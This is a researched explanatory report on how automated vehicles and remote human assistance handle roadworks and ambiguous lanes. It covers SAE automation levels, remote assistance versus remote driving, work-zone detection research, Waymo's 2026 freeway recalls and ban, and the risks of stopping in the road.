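# Human takeover and remote assistance for automated vehicles in unmapped or ambiguous road situations

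## What can happen when a self-driving car cannot tell where to go

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle, has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that can do all of the driving within set conditions without a person watching the road. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement among researchers and practitioners that today's systems cannot handle all the traffic situations that human drivers manage. It describes human assistance over a data link as a way to help with the situations they cannot handle. Roadworks are a common source of these situations.

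A work zone is a stretch of road with temporary signs, cones, barriers or lane closures. At night, a self-driving car might reach one on a road with two lanes in the same direction, where the right lane is closed for resurfacing and all traffic has to merge left. A slanting row of cones marks the merge, but several have fallen over and left a gap wide enough for a car. An arrow board, which is a trailer with a panel of flashing lamps, points left beside the cones, but a permanent sign that was left uncovered still directs through traffic into the right lane. The old painted lines run straight on, and the car's stored map shows both lanes open. An experienced driver would probably slow down, give the arrow board more weight than the permanent sign, and follow the car in front. The ADS has to reach the same result from sensor data and a map that conflict.

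### Four responses, and who drives in each

Driving here means the "dynamic driving task". The engineering association SAE International defines this task in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. The task includes planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, but not choosing the destination.

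The simplest response is to stop, with the ADS driving until the car is stationary. Engineers call the stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition, and the driving that leads to it, such as pulling onto the shoulder, a minimal risk manoeuvre. In the night scene, the shoulder may be behind the cones. The car would then stop in the only open lane, and someone would still have to get it past the roadworks.

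If a person is sitting in the driver's seat, the ADS can hand over control by giving a takeover request, a signal that the person must resume driving (SAE's term is "request to intervene", and regulations often use "transition demand"). The person then steers, brakes and watches the road. The time budget is the time between the signal and the point where the ADS can no longer handle the situation. Here it depends on how far ahead of the cones the software detects the conflict.

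A car with nobody at the wheel can instead send a request to a distant person. In remote assistance, that person looks at the camera images and sends back information or advice, for example that the left lane is open, while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates over the data link, and has to cope with latency. Latency is the delay between an event at the car and its appearance on the remote driver's screen, or between the driver's command and its effect on the wheels.

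One response can follow another. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence in which a car reaches a construction site, calls a remote operator, passes through under the operator's guidance, and then continues on its own.

### Why some cars need a person inside

Whether an occupant can help depends on what the maker designed the car to do. SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the distinctions that matter in the work zone are those between Levels 2, 3 and 4.

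At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses. That person is driving the whole time, so no handover is needed at the cones. A Level 2 system is not an ADS, and under the UN regulation on driver assistance (published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database), only an ADS may permit the driver to disengage from the driving task.

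At Level 3, an ADS performs the whole driving task, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. The person in the driver's seat is a fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must take over when the system issues a request. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after that request. One of the standard's examples is a motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. It crosses a short stretch of worn paint by relying on other aids, such as the digital map and the vehicle ahead, and issues a takeover request if the lines disappear for longer. In the night scene, the map is wrong, so the system cannot rely on it in this way.

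In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, said that Level 3 still needs a person because the car cannot guarantee that it will always be able to pull onto a shoulder by itself. It may well be able to, but not, for example, if a failure happens on a bridge that has no shoulders. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own whenever it needs to, so everyone on board can be a passenger, or the car can travel empty. Level 5 also removes the limits of the operational design domain.

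An automation level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so the same driver in the same car may be a fallback-ready user in a motorway jam and an ordinary driver ten minutes later. The level also reflects the role that the maker assigned to the system, so a Level 4 label is not evidence that a car will recognise fallen cones. SAE International says nobody can work out that role by observation.

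The new UN rules for automated driving draw a similar distinction under different names. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that ADSF-1 features require a fallback user and ADSF-2 features do not. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described the rules' approval in June 2026 as a global first. One of the two legal instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, is still pending. According to the United Nations' (2026) notice of 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

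### Where advice ends and driving begins

SAE International defines remote assistance as "event-driven" information or advice given to a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system (ADS) cannot manage a situation. The ADS continues to perform the entire driving task. In remote driving, a remote driver performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time and can overrule the ADS on steering and speed.

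Wendling called this one of the hardest issues in the 2021 revision. His example was a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If a person in the operations centre steers it past with a joystick, the car is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car makes the pass by itself, it is Level 4. However, a Level 4 vehicle can sometimes be driven remotely. The standard gives the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that a remote driver brings back to its yard after a failure. That vehicle had already parked itself at the roadside, so it did not depend on the remote driver to reach a minimal risk condition.

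Suppose a remote assistant helps the car at the cones by drawing a line on the screen that bends into the left lane and runs past the roadworks. The assistant confirms the line, and the car follows it. Companies differ in how they let staff give such advice, but a drawn path is hard to classify under any definition. SAE classes it as assistance. In one of the standard's examples, a remote person gives a Level 4 car "a new pathway" around unannounced roadworks, and the car completes its trip automatically. Yet SAE also lists manoeuvre planning as a driving subtask and defines anyone who performs part of the driving task in real time as a driver. The assistant arguably planned the manoeuvre by drawing the line, which would make them a driver under that definition.

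The usual defence is that the ADS still does the driving that matters, because it chooses the speed, watches for workers and brakes if one steps out. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, makes this argument, stating that the ADS may need support for "tactical functions" while it continues to perform the entire driving task. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines a tactical function to include planning and deciding manoeuvres, such as whether to change lanes. A lot therefore depends on what "support" means. The person is giving advice if the software checks the line against its sensors and can reject it, but is hard to distinguish from a driver if the software follows the line without checking.

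Shi and colleagues turn that intuition into a test for distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving. They work at BASt (Germany's federal road research institute), the German Aerospace Center, universities and two companies, Valeo and T-Systems. They divide the car's software into three stages. In the Sense stage, it locates the car, identifies objects and predicts their movement. In the Plan stage, it chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed profile. In the Act stage, it turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. A remote person who gives input at Sense or Plan is assisting, while one who sends input directly to the controllers or actuators is driving. Telling the car "That object is an empty bag" is assistance at the Sense stage. The drawn line is assistance at the Plan stage, where the software can still verify it, replan or override it.

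Shi and colleagues accept an odd result of this test, which is that the remote person's equipment does not determine whether they are driving or assisting. Suppose an ADS mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and a remote person turns a steering wheel to show how to deal with it. The person is assisting if the car uses this input only as information that the object is harmless, and the wheel never moves the car. Drawing a path with a mouse would be remote driving if the software passed the path straight to the car's controllers.

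Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a "technical supervisor" may approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggest another one, but the car must check the manoeuvre and may refuse it. Shi and colleagues therefore class the supervisor as a remote assistant. Germany has also allowed remote driving since December 2025, under a separate ordinance limited to five years.

This definition is clearer than SAE's, but it is not easy to apply from outside, because a regulator or crash investigator would need to know how the maker's software handles each input. The test also assumes that the software has separable stages, while some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decision. It may be hard to say at which stage a person's advice enters such a model. A Japanese paper for the UN working group, as summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited visibility into the decisions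 of these systems among the regulatory concerns.

The label "assistance" also does not establish that the car can keep itself safe. SAE's pathway example places the roadworks inside the operational design domain. Many real work zones may lie outside it, and Brettin and colleagues note that the standard does not directly address remote help there. Shi and colleagues address this case by requiring the assistant to monitor the car continuously if the assistant marks an area as drivable and the car ignores an object it had detected, because the car's collision avoidance may no longer be reliable. In the night scene, the assistant would then be the main safeguard for anyone standing behind the cones.

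### The same words for different jobs

The dispute over the drawn path would be easier to settle if people used terms consistently. Shi and colleagues reviewed the literature and standards and found that people use the same term for different tasks and several terms for the same task. A paper by Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom for a UN road-safety group uses "remote management" to cover driving, monitoring and assistance, while a 2022 survey uses it for work unrelated to driving, such as dispatching cars or talking to passengers. SAE avoids the term "teleoperation" because it is used inconsistently.

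Definitions differ on whether someone who stops a vehicle remotely in an emergency is driving it. Suppose a remote assistant sees a worker step out and presses a stop button. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance and counts it as remote driving if it is made from beyond line of sight. Shi and colleagues report another view, from a 2025 paper on control centres that two of them, Maria-Magdalena Wolf and Frank Diermeyer, wrote with others. That paper classes triggering a safe stop as "remote intervention", which is neither assistance nor driving.

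The UN rules have not yet resolved this. In April 2026 the British research group WMG counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft regulation, which defined only remote termination (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In October the United Kingdom proposed sorting the terms into four groups: remote termination (disabling an ADS feature), fleet management, assistance and driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027 on topics for new voluntary guidance, including remote assistance and work zones.

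### What every response depends on

Shi and colleagues point out that a remote person who is already monitoring the car can step in without being asked. An occupant in the driver's seat who is looking at the road can do the same. If nobody is watching, all four responses depend on the ADS detecting that something is wrong. If the software gives the stored map and the painted lines more weight than a few fallen cones, the car may drive through the gap at normal speed without calling anyone. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. Once the system does ask for help, the outcome depends on the helper's situation awareness, which means understanding what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. An occupant who looks up from a film has to gain that understanding within the time budget, in the dark. A remote assistant has to gain it from camera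 images that may not show which cones have fallen or which sign the crew forgot to cover.

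## Why roadworks confuse automated vehicles, and when the car does not notice

An automated driving system (ADS) looks up the road in a stored map, detects the objects, signs and markings around the car, infers which part of the road is open, and then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. Roadworks can disrupt each of these steps, sometimes without the software detecting any conflict.

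### From the stored map to a chosen path

Robotaxis (driverless taxis) usually carry a map far more detailed than the one in a phone. It records where each lane runs, which way traffic flows, the speed limit and which lanes connect. The car finds its position by matching sensor readings to landmarks in the map, and it relies on the map for road its sensors cannot reach yet. This assumes the road has not changed since the company last surveyed it. A crew can close a lane in the evening and reopen it before morning, so the map may be wrong for a single night.

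The car therefore has to detect the roadworks itself. Software learns to do this from example images, and images of work zones are scarce. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, note that nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, contains only 19 sequences with work zones. Their search software found fewer than 1,000 work-zone images in two other large collections, 0.4% of one and 2.3% of the other.

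To fill the gap, the team at Carnegie Mellon University assembled 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities. They outlined 15 kinds of object, from cones and drums to workers and police vehicles, and catalogued 360 different sign texts. They then tested two general-purpose detectors, which are meant to find any object that a user names in words. These scored 2.9 and 4.2 on average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects, locates them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. An older type of detector that the team trained on the new images scored about 30.

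That is a large improvement on average, but the trained detector scored only 16 on small objects, compared with 44 on objects that took up a large part of the image. Objects that look small are usually far away, so the detector did worst at the distances where a car at freeway speed most needs the warning. An existing text reader also did worse on small signs, getting only 13% of the words right, compared with 56% on work-zone signs overall. Cropping and enlarging each small sign first raised the 13% to about 35%.

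Roadwork equipment such as barriers, striped panels and police cars also varies between cities in the same country. Ghosh and colleagues found that adding labelled images from more cities raised the detection score by 7.4 points. Because labelling images in every new city is expensive, they also tested methods that adapt a detector to a new city without labels. On a more lenient version of the score, the adapted detector was still 5.4 points behind on cones and 20.7 points behind on vertical panels than one that had labelled examples from all the cities. A company that moves into a new city may therefore find that its software is worse at detecting the local equipment, at least at first.

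Even perfect object detection would not be enough to determine where the car may go. In one of the dataset's sequences, a worker turns a STOP sign to SLOW as a truck passes. The objects in the scene stay the same, but the car may proceed only once the sign reads SLOW. Cones do not always mark a closure either. About a fifth of the images did not clearly show active roadworks, and the team gives the example of a cone in a car park.

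In the night scene, the ADS has to infer that a broken row of cones is still a boundary, which a person does without thinking. Software that treats each cone only as an obstacle will treat the gap between two cones as free space that the car can fit through. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model that produces text from images could describe this kind of layout. After training on their dataset, the model still reported objects that were not there. Giving it a detector's list of objects reduced these errors, but it then left out some objects and how they were arranged.

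For the last step, the team trained a model to predict, from a camera image, the trajectory a human driver took through each work zone. It got 75% of paths and 54% of end points to within half a degree of the driver's route. Half a degree is about 0.4 metres to the side at a distance of 50 metres, and 0.9 metres at 100 metres. A US freeway lane is about 3.6 metres wide, so a car with errors of that size would usually stay in the correct lane, but nearly half of the end points missed by more. The test also marks down safe paths that differ from the driver's, and it is lenient in ignoring the width of the car.

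These figures don't measure how well commercial robotaxis handle roadworks, because the models are old and robotaxi companies train on their own recordings and often add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The figures also leave out night driving, since nearly all the images show daylight and good weather. Research on detection continues, for example in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026), from a project funded by Germany's transport ministry. The dataset's lasting lesson is probably that many separate things have to go right before a car can choose the correct lane.

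Besides predicting a human driver's path, a commercial planner generates several possible trajectories and scores each one for risks such as a collision, hard braking or leaving the lane. The software may therefore detect the cones correctly and still steer between them if it scores another hazard as worse than entering the closed lane.

### Telling the car in advance

A road agency usually knows about a planned closure before any car reaches it. The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), which the US Department of Transportation started, is a common format for sharing that knowledge. Agencies publish and update data files online, and map companies and vehicle operators download them. Each entry gives a work zone's location, its start and end times and its effect on traffic, such as "some lanes closed". A related feed covers equipment, and can include the location of an arrow board with a data link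 and the arrow it is showing. In the case of the fallen cones, such a feed could correct the map before the car came within sight of the merge.

Coverage is uneven, because publishing is voluntary and an agency can list only the work it knows about. Emergency repairs and short utility jobs are probably the most likely to be missing. Entries can also be wrong, because crews start late, finish early or cancel for rain. The format lets an agency mark a time or position as verified or estimated. Lane-by-lane detail is optional, so an entry may show that one of two lanes is closed without showing which. If an entry places the first cone 200 metres too far down the road, a car that relies on it will still be in the closed lane when it reaches the actual cone. A feed therefore cannot simply replace the stored map, and is more useful as a reason for the car to slow down or request help.

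### When the car should ask

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the lane ahead is closed. If the car drives on, the expected cost is p multiplied by the cost of entering a closed lane. Asking a remote assistant also costs something, including the assistant's time and the delay to passengers and to traffic behind. A simple rule is to ask when

p × (cost of entering a closed lane) > cost of asking.

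If entering a closed lane counts as 1,000 units of harm and asking counts as 1, the car should ask whenever p is above 0.001. The numbers are illustrative, but the threshold should be low because hitting a worker is much worse than a short delay. The rule assumes that the assistant answers correctly and in time. If answers prevented only 80% of wrong entries, the threshold would rise slightly, to 1 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.00125.

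A car whose software estimates p at 0.05 has recognised its uncertainty. The expected cost of driving on is 50, far more than the cost of asking, so the car sends a request. If the lane is closed but the software estimates p at 0.0005, the expected cost is only 0.5, less than the cost of asking, and the car drives into the lane. It will do so every time it meets that scene, because the same software will produce the same estimate. More skilled remote assistants would not help with this unrecognised error, because the car would not send them a request.

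The software can produce an estimate that low even when every sensor works. Suppose the map, the painted lines and the uncovered permanent sign each count 20 to 1 in favour of the right lane being open, while the arrow board and the remaining cones together count 4 to 1 in favour of it being closed. If the software starts from even odds and treats the first three as independent, it multiplies 20 × 20 × 20 to get 8,000, then divides by 4 to get odds of 2,000 to 1 that the lane is open, or a p of about 0.0005. But the map, the paint and the sign all describe the road as it was before the crew arrived, so roadworks make all three wrong at once. If the software counted them as a single piece of evidence, the odds would be 5 to 1 and p would be about 0.17, so the car would request help. A neural network does not do this calculation explicitly, but it can learn to make the same error from training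 data in which map, paint and signs nearly always agree.

A data feed can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose a feed lists 60% of real closures and also, because of stale entries, 6% of open lanes. An entry for the lane ahead is ten times as likely if the lane is closed as if it is open, so finding one raises p from 0.0005 to about 0.005, enough for the car to request help. But if the software starts at 0.002 and finds no entry, p falls to about 0.00085, just under the threshold. A patchy feed can therefore prevent a request that the car would otherwise have made, and software that treated the feed as complete would make this worse.

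Estimates this small are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that the true rate of closures is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 cases in which cones were in view and the software gave a low estimate, and the lane would have to be open in all of them. The whole ROADWork collection contains just over 5,000 work zones. A large robotaxi fleet can gather far more, but someone still has to determine which lanes were really closed.

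A good estimate of p is not enough if the software sets the penalty for entering a closed lane too low. If the penalty were 50 units instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.02, and the car would drive on without asking at a 1% chance of closure. One of Waymo's May 2026 recalls shows a similar gap between detecting a hazard and acting on it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company's cars could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping.

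### Waymo's first freeway recall

Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, first drove passengers on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The best account of what went wrong the following spring is Waymo's own chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall form it submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

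The first six events happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs, drove past them and entered construction zones. The zones were planned in advance, so information about them existed before the cars set out. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures that included better awareness of, and response to, freeway closures.

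On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. It covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the cars and could fix them with a software update, so it had no other owners to notify and no need to bring the cars to a workshop.

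Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because the ADS wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is an unrecognised error like the one in the example above, where p is far too low. Giving too much weight to other hazards is a fault in the costs, and it can occur even when the software has detected the cones. The two faults need different repairs, since better cone detection would not help if the planner's costs still allowed it to cross the cones. The filing joins the two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven cars were affected by each.

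Five of the events happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. This grouping matters because cars running the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistake for as long as the cones stay where they are, whereas after one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly. Shared software could also help the company, because a single confirmed entry, if someone notices it quickly, would be enough to warn every other car away from that stretch of road.

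In the first version of its filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" but gave little detail. The amended version of 2 July describes the finished remedy. New software improved the recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car entered a freeway construction zone.

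Parts of this remedy depend on the ability that had failed, since a car slows down in a construction zone only if it detects that it may be in one. Remote assistance, as Waymo describes it here, begins after the car has entered the zone, so it could shorten a dangerous drive but not prevent it. The work on pre-planned zones is the exception, because a road agency's list of closures does not depend on the car's cameras. Such a list would have been relevant to all six Phoenix events.

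Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, which may be when the public could notice it.

### The autumn events and the second recall

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the second set of recall documents (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

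By then Waymo had tried to fix the problem three times, with the measures after the Phoenix events, the June software and the 6 November update, and each time its cars had entered closed lanes again. The repairs may still have helped, because the company had extended its freeway service to Miami in May and Austin in September, so its cars were probably passing more work zones than before. Eleven entries in 40 days is few for a service that gives more than half a million rides a week, or nearly 3 million over that period, but only some of those rides used a freeway, and fewer still passed a closed lane. Without knowing how many did, nobody outside the company can calculate how often the software gets a closure wrong, or whether the June update improved it.

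On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) prohibited Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, because their repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited one incident in which three cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another in which a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A department spokesperson dated these incidents to 5 and 6 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. The Burlingame incident therefore seems to be separate from the one that Waymo's filing dates to 9 November, although both involved three cars.

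The department also noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective actions by Waymo, according to CBS News. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. A promise to route cars around known closures might not be enough, because the department is asking for evidence of the ability itself.

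Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086 for closed freeway lanes, together with a separate recall about traffic that police direct by hand. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including cars with the sixth-generation ADS as well as the fifth, so Waymo evidently does not consider the newer system free of the fault. According to Rivers, the interim remedy removes the cars' ability to use freeways. This prevents them from entering more closed freeway lanes but does not improve how the software handles such lanes. The permanent fix was still not ready on 30 November.

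### Waymo's reply and its safety record

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In a statement that Wilkins reproduces, the company called the two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". It also says its cars are safer than human drivers overall, and Rivers mentions its figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

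The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* offers some outside support for the general claim. It reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road. Human drivers are also a poor standard for safety in work zones. Ghosh and colleagues cite 954 deaths and 42,151 injuries in US work zones in 2021.

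Closed lanes make up a tiny part of the miles behind an overall figure such as 95%, so the cars could handle them badly without changing that figure much. A robotaxi in a closed lane also endangers the crew working there, as well as its passengers. None of the 11 entries led to a collision, but 11 are too few to show much about how dangerous each one was. If the entries were independent, this record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of collision as high as 24% per entry. The entries came in clusters, so the evidence is probably weaker than that.

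For the moment, people are doing the noticing. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

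## Stopping as the first response, and when stopping is dangerous

Even if an automated driving system (ADS) notices the conflict at the cones, it has to act before anyone can help. If nobody is at the wheel, it will usually slow down, then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop if it is still unsure. The risk is minimal only compared with the car's other options at that moment. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a stopped car may still be at unacceptable risk.

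### From trigger to standstill

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 triggers for the manoeuvre, including failed sensors, lost radio links, sudden fog and a driver who does not take over. They sort these triggers into failures inside the operational design domain (the conditions the ADS is designed for), arrivals at its limits, and events the designers did not consider. The night scene fits all three groups, which include roadworks with special signals, incorrect markings and temporary outside instructions. The trigger also determines what has to change before the car can leave. For example, fog may lift while the car waits, but the cones will probably be there until morning.

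The software then chooses a stopping place. The simplest stop is to brake in a straight line. Staying within a curving lane also requires steering and lane detection, and reaching the shoulder may require a gap in the next lane. Better stopping places are therefore harder to reach, and the car may already have a fault.

A planner can reject unsuitable stopping places with a few constraints. *Clothoid Curve-based Emergency-Stopping Path Planning with Adaptive Potential Field for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which deals with expressways, requires the stopping point to lie outside restricted areas and the predicted paths of other vehicles, and the car to have room to brake. Braking gently at 2 m/s², a car needs about 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 210 metres from 105 km/h (65 mph). If the ADS is driving at 105 km/h and detects a freeway closure only 150 metres ahead, it has to brake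 harder to stop in time.

The car then brakes, steers to the chosen place and switches on its hazard lights. While it waits, it can check its own systems and send camera images to a remote assistant. Kröger and Brettin report that under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave this state only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot move the car away, only a driver at the scene may move it. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure for leaving a stop in the EU, German, Swiss or US requirements.

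### Where the car could stop at the cones

Suppose the night scene is on a city street with a 50 km/h limit. The best place to stop is probably a side street or a free space at the kerb before the merge, if the ADS detects the closure early enough. Failing that, the car could stop in the right lane just before the first cone. Other traffic has to leave that lane anyway, although the stopped car might hide the cones from drivers behind it. Stopping in the left lane would block the only way through, including for ambulances. The closed part of the right lane has no through traffic, but the crew is working there.

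On a freeway with no shoulder, the car would need an exit instead of a side street, and it may have passed the last one several kilometres back. Stopping short of the cones is also much more dangerous there, because a driver who merges late may come upon the stopped car at 105 km/h. A vehicle at that speed has more than four times the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h.

Kröger and Brettin reach a similar ranking. They see a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane, either back into traffic or onto the shoulder. In a city they would still try to clear the lane, but they consider the danger lower because speeds differ less and drivers are more used to stopped cars. Moving the car is also risky because the remote link may drop partway, a faulty car may swerve into the next lane, and other drivers do not expect a stationary car to set off. The ranking is based on expert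 judgement, not crash rates.

### When the car behind cannot react in time

The braking itself can also cause a crash. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a remotely driven car that loses its data link and brakes to a halt in its lane. They took about 186,000 starting positions from drone recordings of a straight urban road, each with a human driver following another vehicle. They varied the following driver's reaction time and used two models of human braking.

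When the front car braked at 3.4 m/s² and the driver behind took one second to react, 8% to 9% of the runs ended in a collision. With a two-second reaction time, 49% to 73% did, depending on the model. Halving the front car's braking reduced the two-second figures to 19% and 35%. Gentler braking makes a rear-end collision less likely, but the front car also travels farther before it stops and could hit something ahead.

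These percentages are not crash rates for real roads, because the simulation assumes that the link has already failed and that someone is following, and many starting positions are successive moments from the same pair of vehicles. The results mostly reflect how closely people follow. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second hits the first whenever its gap, measured in seconds, is shorter than its driver's reaction time. Many drivers leave less than two seconds, which is 28 metres at 50 km/h.

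The simulated car also had no ADS. A car with a working ADS can watch the traffic behind it, brake more gently and look for a better place to stop. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against blind braking as a standard response, but weaker evidence against a planned stop.

### Remote help only where the car can stop by itself

The simulation led to the 2026 paper in which Brettin and colleagues tie remote operation to the car's ability to stop safely without a connection. They consider what happens if the link fails while a remote person is helping a car through roadworks. If the roadworks are inside the ADS's operational design domain, the ADS can stop the car safely, but it is unclear why it needed help. If they are outside it, the help made sense, but the only backup is an ADS that was not designed to work there.

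Brettin and colleagues count a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the car takes account of its surroundings, so blind braking does not qualify even if no harm results. They also distinguish a minimal risk condition from a "safe state", which is one without unreasonable risk. A car stopped in a fast lane may be in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

One proposal is to give remote operation, including both remote assistance and remote driving, its own operational design domain. This domain would include only conditions in which the car can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. It can be wider than the automated driving system's domain, because a dedicated stopping system does not have to complete the trip.

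One example is a highway with an 80 km/h limit. The ADS drives in dry weather. In rain it cannot continue, but a remote operator can take over because the car can still stop itself safely if the link drops. In snow, the car has no system that can stop it safely. The highway therefore meets the safe-stop requirement in sun or rain, but a snowy, hilly road does not, however good the mobile network is.

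The main advantage is that nobody has to prove a mobile network will never fail, which is probably impossible. The drawback is that remote operation can no longer cover every situation the ADS cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues accept that the stopping system would amount to Level 4 automation, since no driver is there to back it up.

This is demanding in roadworks, for example. If the link drops while the car is in a single open lane between cones and a barrier, the best place to stop may be beyond the last cone. To get there, the car would need most of the abilities it lacked when it asked for help. The rule also depends on the car or the operator recognising where the permitted conditions end, so it would not stop a car that fails to notice it has entered a construction zone.

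### What companies say happens if nobody answers

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance, including what happens when the connection fails. The driverless-truck company Aurora replied that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional wrote that its car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop. If remote staff cannot resolve the problem, Motional may send people to the car. Nuro wrote that its vehicles automatically come to "a safe state" after a total loss of connection, but did not define the term. Zoox said its robotaxis can pull over without a connection, and Waymo said its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over.

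Waymo's approach makes sense when only the link has failed, because the ADS can still perceive the road and steer, and an immediate stop could add a new hazard. But if the car was already waiting for advice at the cones when the link failed, driving on doesn't help unless the ADS can identify the open lane.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, questions these assurances because they assume that a car can get off the road without guidance. The office did not test this assumption, and none of the companies' letters gives a figure for how often their cars can do this.

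Some companies seem to expect that a car will sometimes stop in a dangerous place, because they have tools for moving it. Waymo's letter to the senator describes one for a car stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At the time of the letter, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. A 20-metre path takes about 22 seconds at that speed, and the tool doesn't help where there is no shoulder. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort, partly to move it out of a "compromising position".

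Public incidents are more direct evidence that stopping can cause problems. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects reports of automated vehicles whose stops caused trouble, and proposes that cars take instructions from people nearby. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach, clustered in travel lanes, and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a car in Austin reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. Cars also stopped in the road during the San Francisco blackout.

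This collection cannot be used to estimate how often stops go wrong, because cars that pull over without trouble rarely make the news. It does include cases where the assumption failed, and such failures are probably more common in some road situations than in others. Whatever prevents a car from telling which lane is open may also prevent it from telling where it is safe to stop. So a high success rate on ordinary streets would be weak evidence that cars can stop safely at roadworks.

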